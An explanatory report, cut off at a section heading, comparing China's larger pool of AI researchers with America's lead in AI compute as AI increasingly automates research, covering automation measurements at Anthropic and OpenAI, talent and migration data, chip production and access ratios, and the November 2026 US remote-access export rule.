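# China's AI talent and America's compute lead when AI research is automated

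## What is being compared, and how far has AI research been automated?

China and the United States are the two leading countries in artificial intelligence (AI). China trains more scientists and engineers, while American companies control far more of the chips used to build and run AI models. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of December 2026, projects that under lenient controls the computing capacity installed in the United States will peak in 2027 at seven times what Chinese firms can reach. People used to do all the research, and chips only ran what they designed. AI models now do a good part of the research themselves, and they run on chips, which may make the American advantage worth more and the Chinese one worth less. The size of this effect depends on which parts of the research are now automated.

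### Inputs and stages

Progress in AI depends on five inputs. Research labour is the thinking and coding that goes into research, whether people or machines do it. Compute is the processing capacity of AI accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's H200 or the Ascend series from China's Huawei. Data is the material models learn from, including text, code and practice tasks with graded answers. Electricity powers the data centres. Money buys the other four, but it is little help where a government forbids the sale.

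One input can also be turned into another, as when compute replaces labour in producing data. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, held a workshop on automating AI research. An employee of a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to make around a thousand practice environments for training future models. *When AI Builds AI*, the workshop's report (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), points out that one person could never have made so many alone.

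AI models are developed and used in three stages, all of which require chips. Researchers first run experiments, often small training runs, to test ideas. The compute they use for this is experiment compute. The second stage is a full training run, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes its two parts. Pretraining produces a raw model that has learned the patterns in a large amount of text, and reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. The third stage is inference, which means running the trained model to produce output.

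An automated researcher runs on inference, just as a chatbot does. It is a trained model that works in a loop, reading files, writing code, starting experiments and reading the results. A company that automates its research therefore needs chips to run both the model and its experiments, and it could otherwise use those chips to serve paying customers.

### One research project, step by step

Toner and colleagues divide AI research into two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas get compute. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and look for efficiency gains. The scientist's job depends heavily on "research taste", the field's term for judging what is worth trying. AI has been slowest to take over this part of the work, where a country with many good researchers would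 also hope to keep an advantage.

A project at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, went through every step of the research to test whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The scale ran from how well the weak supervisor does alone to how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in about a week, while a group of Claude agents, models that act on their own over many steps, closed 97%. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared findings with one another and tried again. They worked for 800 cumulative hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or about $22.50 an hour. People had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, which helped a great deal, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

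Some steps of AI research are more automated than others. Claude writes most of the code at Anthropic and is very good at running experiments towards a goal that someone else has set. The company gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make that code run faster without failing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The gains depend on how much room for improvement the starting code has, so they are useful for comparing Claude with a person on the same code but don't imply that real training would run 52 times faster.

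AI now does some of the analysis of results too. After a routine upgrade at Anthropic, tens of thousands of training jobs started failing. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the cluster. In about two hours, Claude traced the fault to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two to three days.

Choosing the next idea is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher took a detour, then showed various models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the human's was better. The best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But the human had gone wrong in all of these cases. On a separate set of 127 moments, when the human's next move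 was already strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

People disagree about how much that matters, and much of the argument over talent and compute depends on the answer. Anthropic argues that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart, and that in between researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If that is right, a lab can make a lot of progress with modest taste and many experiments, and the number it can run depends largely on its chips. But if taste is the bottleneck, a lab with better judges of ideas gets more out of every experiment, and a large pool of people to recruit those judges from remains valuable.

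### How much of the work AI does

AI research can be automated to different degrees. Rhodium Group says leading labs have used AI for years to write code and optimise chip operations. In full recursive self-improvement, AI models would build better AI models, which would then do the same, with no human involved. Rhodium says this is not yet possible but may be close.

Automation is easiest to measure in coding. Of the lines of code Anthropic merged to production in May 2026, more than 80% could be traced to Claude, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have given a higher figure, 90% or more, which also includes scripts and experimental code. The company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain.

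Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues that work other than coding limits the pace of research, though some colleagues disagree with the analysis. If a researcher spends half their time coding and coding becomes eight times faster, a project takes 56% as long as before, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. If coding took no time at all, research would go only twice as fast.

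Staff perceive a bigger effect. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, citing METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, tried to cover all of the company's AI research and development. It estimates that Claude led 26% of that work in August, up from under 1% in February. The grades follow a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, where Anson Ho's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* proposed a new way to track the automation of AI research. "AI leads" means that a person gives high-level instructions and supervises while the AI does most of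 the work, as 杨 explains in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现* for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Over 90% of the work had reached the lower grade of "AI collaborates" or better, but none had reached full autonomy. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, so Claude was in effect grading its own share of the work. The rise from under 1% is more informative than the 26% level, provided the grading stayed the same over the half-year.

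OpenAI gives a similar account in *Research acceleration* (2026). The company says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and decide which ideas to pursue. OpenAI aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

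These companies, especially Anthropic, have a stake in how such numbers look. Rhodium Group places Anthropic among those who argue that the United States has limited time to use its compute lead, and that argument grows stronger as AI does more of the research.

Forecasts go further than the measurements. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, cites METR's estimate that AI will have automated over 99% of AI research and development tasks by 2032. METR got this from a simple model that extends current trends. The best known of those trends is the length of software task that a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. IFP says this length doubles roughly every seven months, while Anthropic more recently said about every four, and that difference changes any forecast considerably. The trend in software tasks also doesn't show whether AI's research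 taste will improve at the same rate. The experts at the 2025 workshop did not agree on whether AI progress would speed up or level off.

### Whether progress has sped up

AI could do most research tasks without speeding up progress if something else is the bottleneck. Evidence from summer 2026 was split on whether progress had sped up. Anthropic's benchmarking put its Mythos models on a new, higher trendline. IFP reports that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up in AI capabilities as of August.

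METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, draws on eleven weeks at the company, where METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI built to combine many benchmarks. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

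METR is confident that more training compute does not explain the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's chief executive had made much the same claim in September, without the numbers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

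None of this quite overturns Epoch AI's finding. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because those models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. METR also saw data on unreleased models, which public benchmarks don't cover.

Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The company's public wording was also cautious. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2", whereas METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version of the same report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk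 Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. There is therefore decent evidence of a speed-up at one American company, but not much for the field as a whole. The internal figures from Anthropic and OpenAI also do not show how far Chinese labs have automated their own research.

### What the export controls cover

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first broad controls in October 2022. They require a licence to send China AI accelerators above set performance thresholds, and they restrict the machines and American expertise that Chinese factories would need to make such chips. Later revisions covered chips that Nvidia had redesigned to stay below the thresholds and added the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need. Japan and the Netherlands also limited their own companies'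 exports of chipmaking tools. Chinese developers could still rent American chips in data centres abroad over a network, a practice known as remote access. A rule of November 2026 closes this gap, according to Rhodium Group. The same rule adds licence requirements for five countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, where the risk of diversion to China is high, and it tightens Chinese chip designers' access to foreign foundries, the factories that make chips to other firms' designs. Washington has also loosened some controls, for instance by licensing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China.

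The chip controls don't limit how many engineers China trains. When people did all the research, China therefore still had plenty of talent, one of the two things it needed. Anthropic describes a possible future in which AI systems build their own successors, and the pace of progress depends on the supply of compute or on how quickly better ways to use it are found. An early sign of this shift might appear in company accounts. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking the capital share of research spending, which is roughly the part spent on chips and other equipment instead of salaries. If chips can supply the labour, it is unclear how much advantage a large pool of researchers would give China.

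## How deep is China's pool of AI researchers?

The size of China's lead over the United States in scientists and engineers depends heavily on whether one counts graduates, working AI researchers, or the small groups inside leading labs who decide which ideas get compute. Migration complicates all three counts, because many of the best Chinese-trained researchers work in America.

### Graduates and doctorates

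In 2020 Chinese universities awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering, and American universities awarded about 500,000. Damien Ma of the think tank Carnegie China used these figures in a *Washington Post* article, according to a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026).

At doctoral level the gap is narrower, and its size depends on the definition. The National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026), an official American report, counts about 53,000 science and engineering doctorates in China in 2022 and 45,000 in the United States in 2023, a Chinese lead of 18%. *America's Innovation Future at Risk Without STEM Growth* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, gives 50,970 and 33,820 for 2022, a lead of about 50%. ITIF says China overtook the United States in 2007, while the Board says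 2019. The Board's category seems to be wider, since it includes the social sciences.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* gives a more dramatic pair of numbers, a projection of 77,000 Chinese doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) in 2025 against roughly 40,000 American ones. To reach 77,000, China's total would have had to grow 45% in three years from the Board's 2022 figure. The Board's numbers do show China with twice as many doctorates as America in the fields closest to AI, engineering and computing (30,000 against 15,000).

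All of these figures overstate the number of people who could do AI research. Engineering includes many people who will never train a model. Quality also varies. Ma said in WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S* that China had added more than 2,000 undergraduate AI programmes since 2018, of which a little over 300 were at its most elite universities. A large graduating class helps more with some jobs than others. Americans for Responsible Innovation separates research scientists and research engineers from the engineers who run data centres or turn models into products. China's 7 million software engineers (the United States had 4 million in 2023) are useful for building products, but a lab needs only a few people to choose its research directions.

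China's count of bachelor's degrees also includes many people who go on to spend their careers in America. People on temporary visas earned 61% of American doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024, and China sends the United States more science and engineering doctoral students than any other country does. About 84% of the Chinese who earn such doctorates are still in the United States five years later, and about the same share are there after ten, according to the National Science Board.

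### Working AI researchers

Digital Science, a research technology company, finds a much bigger gap among people already working in the field, with 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网. The company's July 2025 figure for China was 30,000, according to Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined*. China's AI field is growing quickly, but a 70% rise between two reports so close together may partly reflect a change in how the company counts.

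The 2025 analysis used Dimensions, a large database of research output (Digital Science, *New report shows China dominates in AI research*, 2025). Such counts mostly cover people who publish, so they are likely to miss staff at companies that keep their methods secret, and the leading American labs disclose less than they used to.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, almost sixteen times Digital Science's figure. Its data come from the company Zeki, which looks for papers, data deposits and new models, and leaves out China. Comparing the two countries requires figures from the same source, and the best available for the whole working field are Digital Science's 51,000 for China and 14,000 for the United States.

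### Researchers at the top conference

The most useful data on elite researchers come from NeurIPS, a highly selective AI conference. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026, follows the authors of papers accepted there in 2025. The conference took 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. Ma and Yang traced 10,280 of them from first degree to current employer and found that 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States. In 2022 the figures were 27% and 46%. The first such sample, from 2019, had just 11% at Chinese institutions and 59% at American ones, according to Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

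The difference is far larger when researchers are counted by where they trained. In 2025, 57% of these researchers had earned their first degree in China and 13% in the United States. *The Economist* analysed the same conference separately and put China's share at 51%, up from 29% in 2019. It also found that nine of the ten universities that had produced the most authors were Chinese, as 凤凰网 reports.

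The Carnegie numbers have several limitations. The career histories come from profiles that researchers fill in themselves on OpenReview, the site that handles NeurIPS submissions (Stan 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). The 2022 edition used a much smaller random sample, so some of the change since then could be noise, though a swing this large is unlikely to be all noise. A bigger problem is that every author counts equally, whether they had the idea or ran a few of the experiments. Ten thousand people are also far too many to be the group that sets direction at leading labs, so the data describe the pool from which labs recruit that group.

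### Who leaves, who stays and who comes back

Of the elite researchers who took their first degree in China, 37% were at Chinese institutions in 2019, 57% in 2022 and 69% in 2025. In 2025 this group made up 57% of all elite researchers, so its members working in China were about 39% of the total. Researchers from all countries working in China were 41% of the total, so almost all of China's elite researchers took their first degree there. Of the elite researchers who took their first degree in the United States, 89% work there, but they make up only about a third of the country's current elite researchers.

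The Carnegie Endowment study also gives a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States "in 2025" and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures match the difference between where the people in the sample studied and where they now work, so they include someone who left Beijing in 2005. They reflect decades of Chinese students going to America and staying, rather than migration in 2025 alone.

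Most of that older group is still in the United States. CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I* cites a finding that, through 2018, nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in the United States stayed at least five years. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up in 2025 on the 100 researchers of Chinese origin who were at American institutions in the 2019 sample. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of the ten, five became professors at top Chinese universities, two took leadership roles at large technology companies and two founded startups. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, studied at Tsinghua and Carnegie Mellon and in 2023 started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

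Other evidence suggests that more Chinese scientists are returning. ICAS's *Coming Home* reports that about 900 scientists of Chinese origin left the United States in 2010, 48% of them for China. In 2021, about 2,621 left, 67% of them for China. It also cites a survey in which Chinese STEM students in America were roughly split between staying and going home. But the departure figures cover all of science, and students' intentions don't reliably predict what they will do. For AI, the clearest change so far is that fewer Chinese graduates go to America in the first place.

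Part of the reason is that China now has good jobs for them. The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026) quotes Ma calling the country's AI industry "formidable". Chinese companies also recruit abroad. Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou had booths at NeurIPS to attract returnees, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

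American policy pushes in the same direction. A 2020 presidential proclamation bars some Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States, and Ma wants it revoked. The Trump administration has proposed a $103,265 fee on new H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long delays in renewing student visas and customs searches of researchers' phones and laptops. Security reviews, export controls and scrutiny of travel make it still harder to plan a career across the two countries, according to *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026). Li, an analyst quoted in the article, expects star researchers and founders to keep moving while students and mid-career engineers move less. Li says the "tacit layer" stops moving, meaning the know-how that people don't write down.

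### Inside the labs

American labs depend on these migrants, but it is hard to say how much. A leaked list showed that half of the original team at Meta's superintelligence lab came from China, and *The Economist* found that 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university. Both figures come from 凤凰网. They measure different things, since the first is based on where people came from and the second on where they studied. A founding team of hand-picked top researchers also isn't typical of a whole company.

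DeepSeek is the easiest Chinese lab to study because it names its researchers on its papers. The Hoover Institution's *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026) examined the 356 researchers named on the company's seven main papers, up to the release of its V4 model in April 2026. That count gives an idea of how few people a leading lab needs, though it isn't a staff list. Of the 271 researchers whose career histories were available, 145 (53.5%) had never studied or held a post outside Chinese institutions.

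Thirty-one people appear on all seven papers. Only ten of them are in the group with purely Chinese careers, so experience abroad may be more common among these 31 than among DeepSeek's authors as a whole, although missing career histories could explain part of the difference. The 80 authors with any American affiliation are the most cited group, with an average of 4,108 citations each.

The Hoover Institution also reports that 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. This doesn't show that American institutions train researchers who then leave, as Hoover concludes, because people who write papers for a Chinese company are very likely to live in China, wherever the others who studied abroad with them went. Sheehan and Zhuang's 87 out of 100 is better evidence on how many leave, because they started with people who were in America and then looked at where they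 went.

Pay helps explain why so many stay. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year. Junior researchers at DeepSeek earn 50,000 to 100,000 yuan a month, or $100,000 to $200,000 a year including two extra monthly payments. At the exchange rate these figures imply, seven yuan to the dollar, the American salary is about 2.3 times the midpoint of the DeepSeek range. Adjusting for China's lower prices should bring that ratio below two, so Epoch's claim that American salaries are still about twice as high after accounting for purchasing power looks like an overestimate.

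Salaries also exclude shares and signing bonuses. Stan reports that Chinese AI companies have been giving engineers shares to keep them. China's government recruitment schemes have offered world-class researchers signing bonuses of more than $400,000, while American companies have allegedly offered a few top researchers up to $100 million.

### Does China have two to four times as much talent?

People who think China's talent can make up for its lack of chips often point to its population. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* considers the argument that China has four times as many people as America and produces twice as many STEM doctorates, so it might eventually have two to four times as much talent. The AI Futures Project accepts this only hypothetically, because it thinks a shortage of compute would hold China back anyway. It also points out that America recruits from the whole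 world, and it is unsure which country has the advantage in talent.

The available counts support both sides, depending on the row:

| Group | China | United States | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and engineering bachelor's degrees, 2020 | 1.7 million | 0.5 million | 3.4 | 凤凰网 |
| All science and engineering doctorates, 2022 (China) and 2023 (US) | 53,000 | 45,000 | 1.2 | National Science Board |
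| Engineering and computing doctorates, same years | 30,000 | 15,000 | 2.0 | National Science Board |
| Active AI researchers | 51,000 | 14,000 | 3.6 | 凤凰网 |
| NeurIPS 2025 authors, by country of first degree | 57% | 13% | 4.4 | Carnegie Endowment |
| NeurIPS 2025 authors, by country of work | 41% | 34% | 1.2 | Carnegie Endowment |

The last two rows describe the same people. China trained more than four times as many of them as the United States did, but because of migration, only 1.2 times as many work in China as in the United States. Two to four times the American number is therefore a fair estimate of the researchers China trains, and probably of those working there too if Digital Science's count is sound. It is much too high for the elite researchers China employs. The United States, where the best-paying labs are, may well have more of the very top researchers, but nobody has counted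 that group properly.

America's position depends on AI researchers continuing to move there. Stanford HAI finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. These data exclude China, so fewer people are coming from the rest of the world too. More still arrive than leave, but the net inflow has dropped from a rolling average of about 325 in 2022 to 26 in 2025.

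China has attracted few of the people who no longer go to America. Over the past two years it has introduced a visa for scientists and offered generous research grants, yet it still struggles to attract foreigners, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). For every American-trained elite researcher in China there are about 30 Chinese-trained ones in the United States, down from 46 in 2022. America also still has a supply of new researchers from China. Foreign doctoral enrolment in American science and engineering barely changed in 2025, and about 38,000 of those students were Chinese. Foreign enrolment in master's courses in those fields fell by 24%, mostly because fewer Indians came.

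## How large is America's compute lead?

Published estimates of America's compute lead range from about 2:1 to 100:1, mostly because they count different things. Some compare the chips each side makes in a year, some compare the chips installed in each country, and others compare the compute each country's developers can use, including chips they rent abroad. Usable compute matters most for research, since a rented chip runs an experiment as well as one the lab owns.

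### Chips produced

The highest ratio is IFP's August 2026 estimate that America produces 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China. This must count chips that American companies design as American, because factories in Taiwan make most of them. IFP attributes the gap to the controls on chipmaking machines, and adds that China's factories rely on American and allied machines even for the chips they do produce.

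Huawei makes roughly 25 times less compute than Nvidia because it makes fewer chips and each one is less powerful. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, written for Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI accelerators in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's roughly 6 million. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about a seventh as much computing as Nvidia's B300 and half as much as the H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022. SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's, partly because export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China.

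That figure depends heavily on how one compares the chips' performance. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the performance of one H100. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) rates Huawei's older Ascend 910C at 0.76 of an H100 and Nvidia's B200 and B300 at about 2.5. On those ratings, an Nvidia chip is only 3.3 times as powerful as a Huawei one, and Nvidia's total output of computing power is about 13 times Huawei's. Huawei's older chip rates higher than its newer one probably because the two articles compare chips using numbers of different lengths, and chips calculate faster with shorter, less precise numbers. If many of the chips Huawei makes in 2026 are still 910Cs, the true ratio is probably between 13 and 25.

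Both numbers are well below IFP's, which covers whole countries. Google, Amazon and AMD add to the American total, but China has other chip designers too. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investment site's summary of data from market researcher IDC, puts Huawei's shipments in China in the first half of 2026 at 572,000 accelerators. By the same data, Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Cambricon together shipped about 390,000 more. IFP's range therefore looks too high, unless it excludes Chinese-designed chips made in foreign foundries.

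### Chips installed and compute accessible

IFP's estimate of the compute each side can access is much lower, at about 10 to 1. Epoch AI's newest shares, from October 2026, give a similar ratio of about 7 to 1. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the United States has acquired 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022, and China about 10%. China has a larger share of the chips, 18%, but many of them are weak models. Epoch worked mainly from customs records, because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging. This method should work well for Nvidia's chips and less well for any that Huawei makes and packages in China.

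The American share is still rising. Epoch estimated that the United States held about 75% of frontier AI compute at the end of 2025, and the country took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026.

Rhodium Group projects that America's compute lead in 2027 will be 7 to 1 if export controls are lenient and 12 to 1 if they are strictly enforced. Both ratios compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, wherever the chips are. They leave out the data centres that American companies run abroad, so the lead of American companies over Chinese ones should be somewhat larger.

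Production is a yearly flow and access is a stock, but this explains little of the difference between them, because most of the stock is new. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the world's AI compute grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, around 70% of it is less than a year old.

Measuring electrical capacity gives the smallest ratio. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the United States at the end of 2026 and over 24 gigawatts in China, or 2.3 to 1. But these figures include ordinary data centres with few or no AI chips, and Huawei's chips do less computing per watt than Nvidia's. Estimates of the Chinese total also differ by a factor of 15.

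| What is compared | American lead | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Compute produced, by country | 50–100 to 1 | IFP |
| Compute produced in 2026, Nvidia and Huawei | about 25 to 1 | Somala and Bye |
| Compute at one site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee and Huawei's Horinger campus | 14 to 1 | Cottier and Bye |
| Compute accessible | about 10 to 1 | IFP |
| Compute acquired since 2022 | about 7 to 1 | 何 |
| Compute installed in the US, against all compute available to Chinese firms, 2027 | 7 to 1 with lenient controls, 12 to 1 with strict ones | Rhodium Group |
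| Data-centre power, all uses | 2.3 to 1 | Everlyn and colleagues |

For comparing what researchers can use, 7 to 10 is the best range available.

### How 50 to 1 becomes 10 to 1

Chinese developers close most of the production gap by using American chips, and they need only a small share of American output to do so. Suppose China makes 1 unit of compute and the American side makes 50. If Chinese developers obtain 3.6 of those 50 units, or about 7%, they have 4.6 and everyone else has 46.4, a ratio of about 10 to 1. Those 3.6 units would be nearly 80% of Chinese developers' compute. If the production gap were 100 to 1, reaching the same 10 to 1 ratio would take about 8% of American output, which would be nearly 90% of Chinese developers' compute. These figures are simplified because they assign the United States all the compute that China doesn't get.

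The American contribution to China's compute appears smaller in Rhodium's estimate. In its strict scenario, Washington enforces controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 sales, and America's lead in accessible compute doubles from 6:1 to 12:1. If the American total stays about the same, remote access, smuggling and H200 sales must provide about half of the compute available to Chinese firms. The other half would include Nvidia chips that China bought legally in earlier years, so the two estimates are closer than they look.

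IFP lists four ways Chinese developers get this compute. One is licensed sales, which include the H200. IDC's figures suggest such sales are large. Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators into China in the first half of 2026, about a third of the market. That was 44% fewer than a year earlier but still more than Huawei shipped. The figures exclude Nvidia's best chips, the B200 and B300, which it is not allowed to sell there.

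Another route is smuggling, which leaves traces in trade statistics. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, because two countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods travelling through a third country. If the whole gap was smuggling, and each chip cost $40,000 including its share of the server, it would amount to about 80,000 chips, enough for one large data centre. Chips may also be smuggled through other countries.

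A Chinese company can also have chips made abroad by setting up or hiring a firm in a third country to order them from a leading foundry such as TSMC or South Korea's Samsung. IFP said in August that the United States was choosing not to enforce its rules against this, but gave no estimate of how many chips Chinese companies get this way.

### Rented chips, Kimi K3 and Megaspeed

The fourth route is remote access, which until November 2026 was legal even for chips that Nvidia could not sell in China.

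The White House has claimed that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 this way, on Nvidia GB300s in Thailand. IFP, which reports the claim, considers Kimi K3 the best Chinese model as of August. The GB300 is among Nvidia's most advanced products, and export controls bar its sale to China. If the White House is right, Kimi K3's performance is weak evidence of what Chinese labs can do with Chinese chips, or even with the American chips they're allowed to buy. The government may well have intelligence supporting the claim, but it was also preparing to restrict this kind of rental, so the claim was politically useful.

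Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, shows how hard it can be to act against an intermediary. US officials were investigating whether it supplied American AI compute to Chinese customers. Rhodium describes reports, following leaks in November 2026, that the Commerce Department had paused the investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Bureau of Industry and Security. Commerce also spent months holding off on adding Megaspeed to the Entity List, the list of foreign organisations to which American exporters may not send controlled goods without a licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others had pressed for the company to be added.

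On 23 November, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations to the list. The listing makes it harder for Megaspeed to buy more chips, but doesn't affect compute its customers have already used.

### The November 2026 rule

Commerce announced its remote-access rule in mid-November, a week before it listed Megaspeed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Bureau staff normally write such rules.

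Under the main part of the rule, a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the test applies to the customer's ultimate parent company, so a Chinese lab can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner transfers them or starts using them to provide "significant" compute to Chinese customers.

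"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. That's very low for this purpose, since training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, according to Somala and Bye. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by listing a large cluster as several small ones.

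The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent company are exempt if the supplier files reports, which Stan says are monthly. This exemption covers only the five-country requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia would still come under the remote-access control if it served Chinese customers above the threshold.

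A third part deals with foundries. The Bureau already presumed that certain advanced chips were meant for data centres, so it controlled their export unless the manufacturer could show otherwise. The new rule gives foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer isn't on an approved list, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. If the Bureau enforces the rule, intermediaries should become less useful to Chinese companies.

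The rule took effect on publication on 19 November 2026, with a conditional 30-day allowance for shipments already on their way. Data centres that were already providing significant compute to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Public comments close on 19 January, and the Bureau could still change the rule afterwards. So the ratios from August, and probably much of the Chinese research now under way, reflect the arrangements before the rule.

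To enforce the rule, suppliers and officials will need to know who rents the chips, who ultimately owns the customer, which data centres are connected and whether any of this has changed since the sale. The rule also exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, but an operator can't easily tell from outside whether a customer is using the chips for recommendations or to train a language model.

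IFP supports the proposed Chip Security Act, which would require chips to confirm their location. This would help against smuggling but not against remote access, because remote users don't need to move the chip. A registry of customers, which IFP also proposes, would be more useful against remote access. According to Stan, Commerce has threatened to impose import restrictions and further licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion. Megaspeed's case suggests that a lack of will to act may hinder enforcement as much as a lack of information.

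A Chinese lab could in principle rent 700 H100s at each of many unconnected sites and stay under the threshold at every site, provided no other Chinese customers used those sites. It would struggle to train one large model on these scattered chips, but it could run many copies of an automated researcher on them, because each copy needs only a few chips.

A licence requirement could still allow some Chinese access. In one of Rhodium's scenarios, the Trump administration channels Chinese remote access through American cloud companies, where Washington could at least see it. The gap in accessible compute would then depend on how many licences the Bureau grants.

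### One project or many

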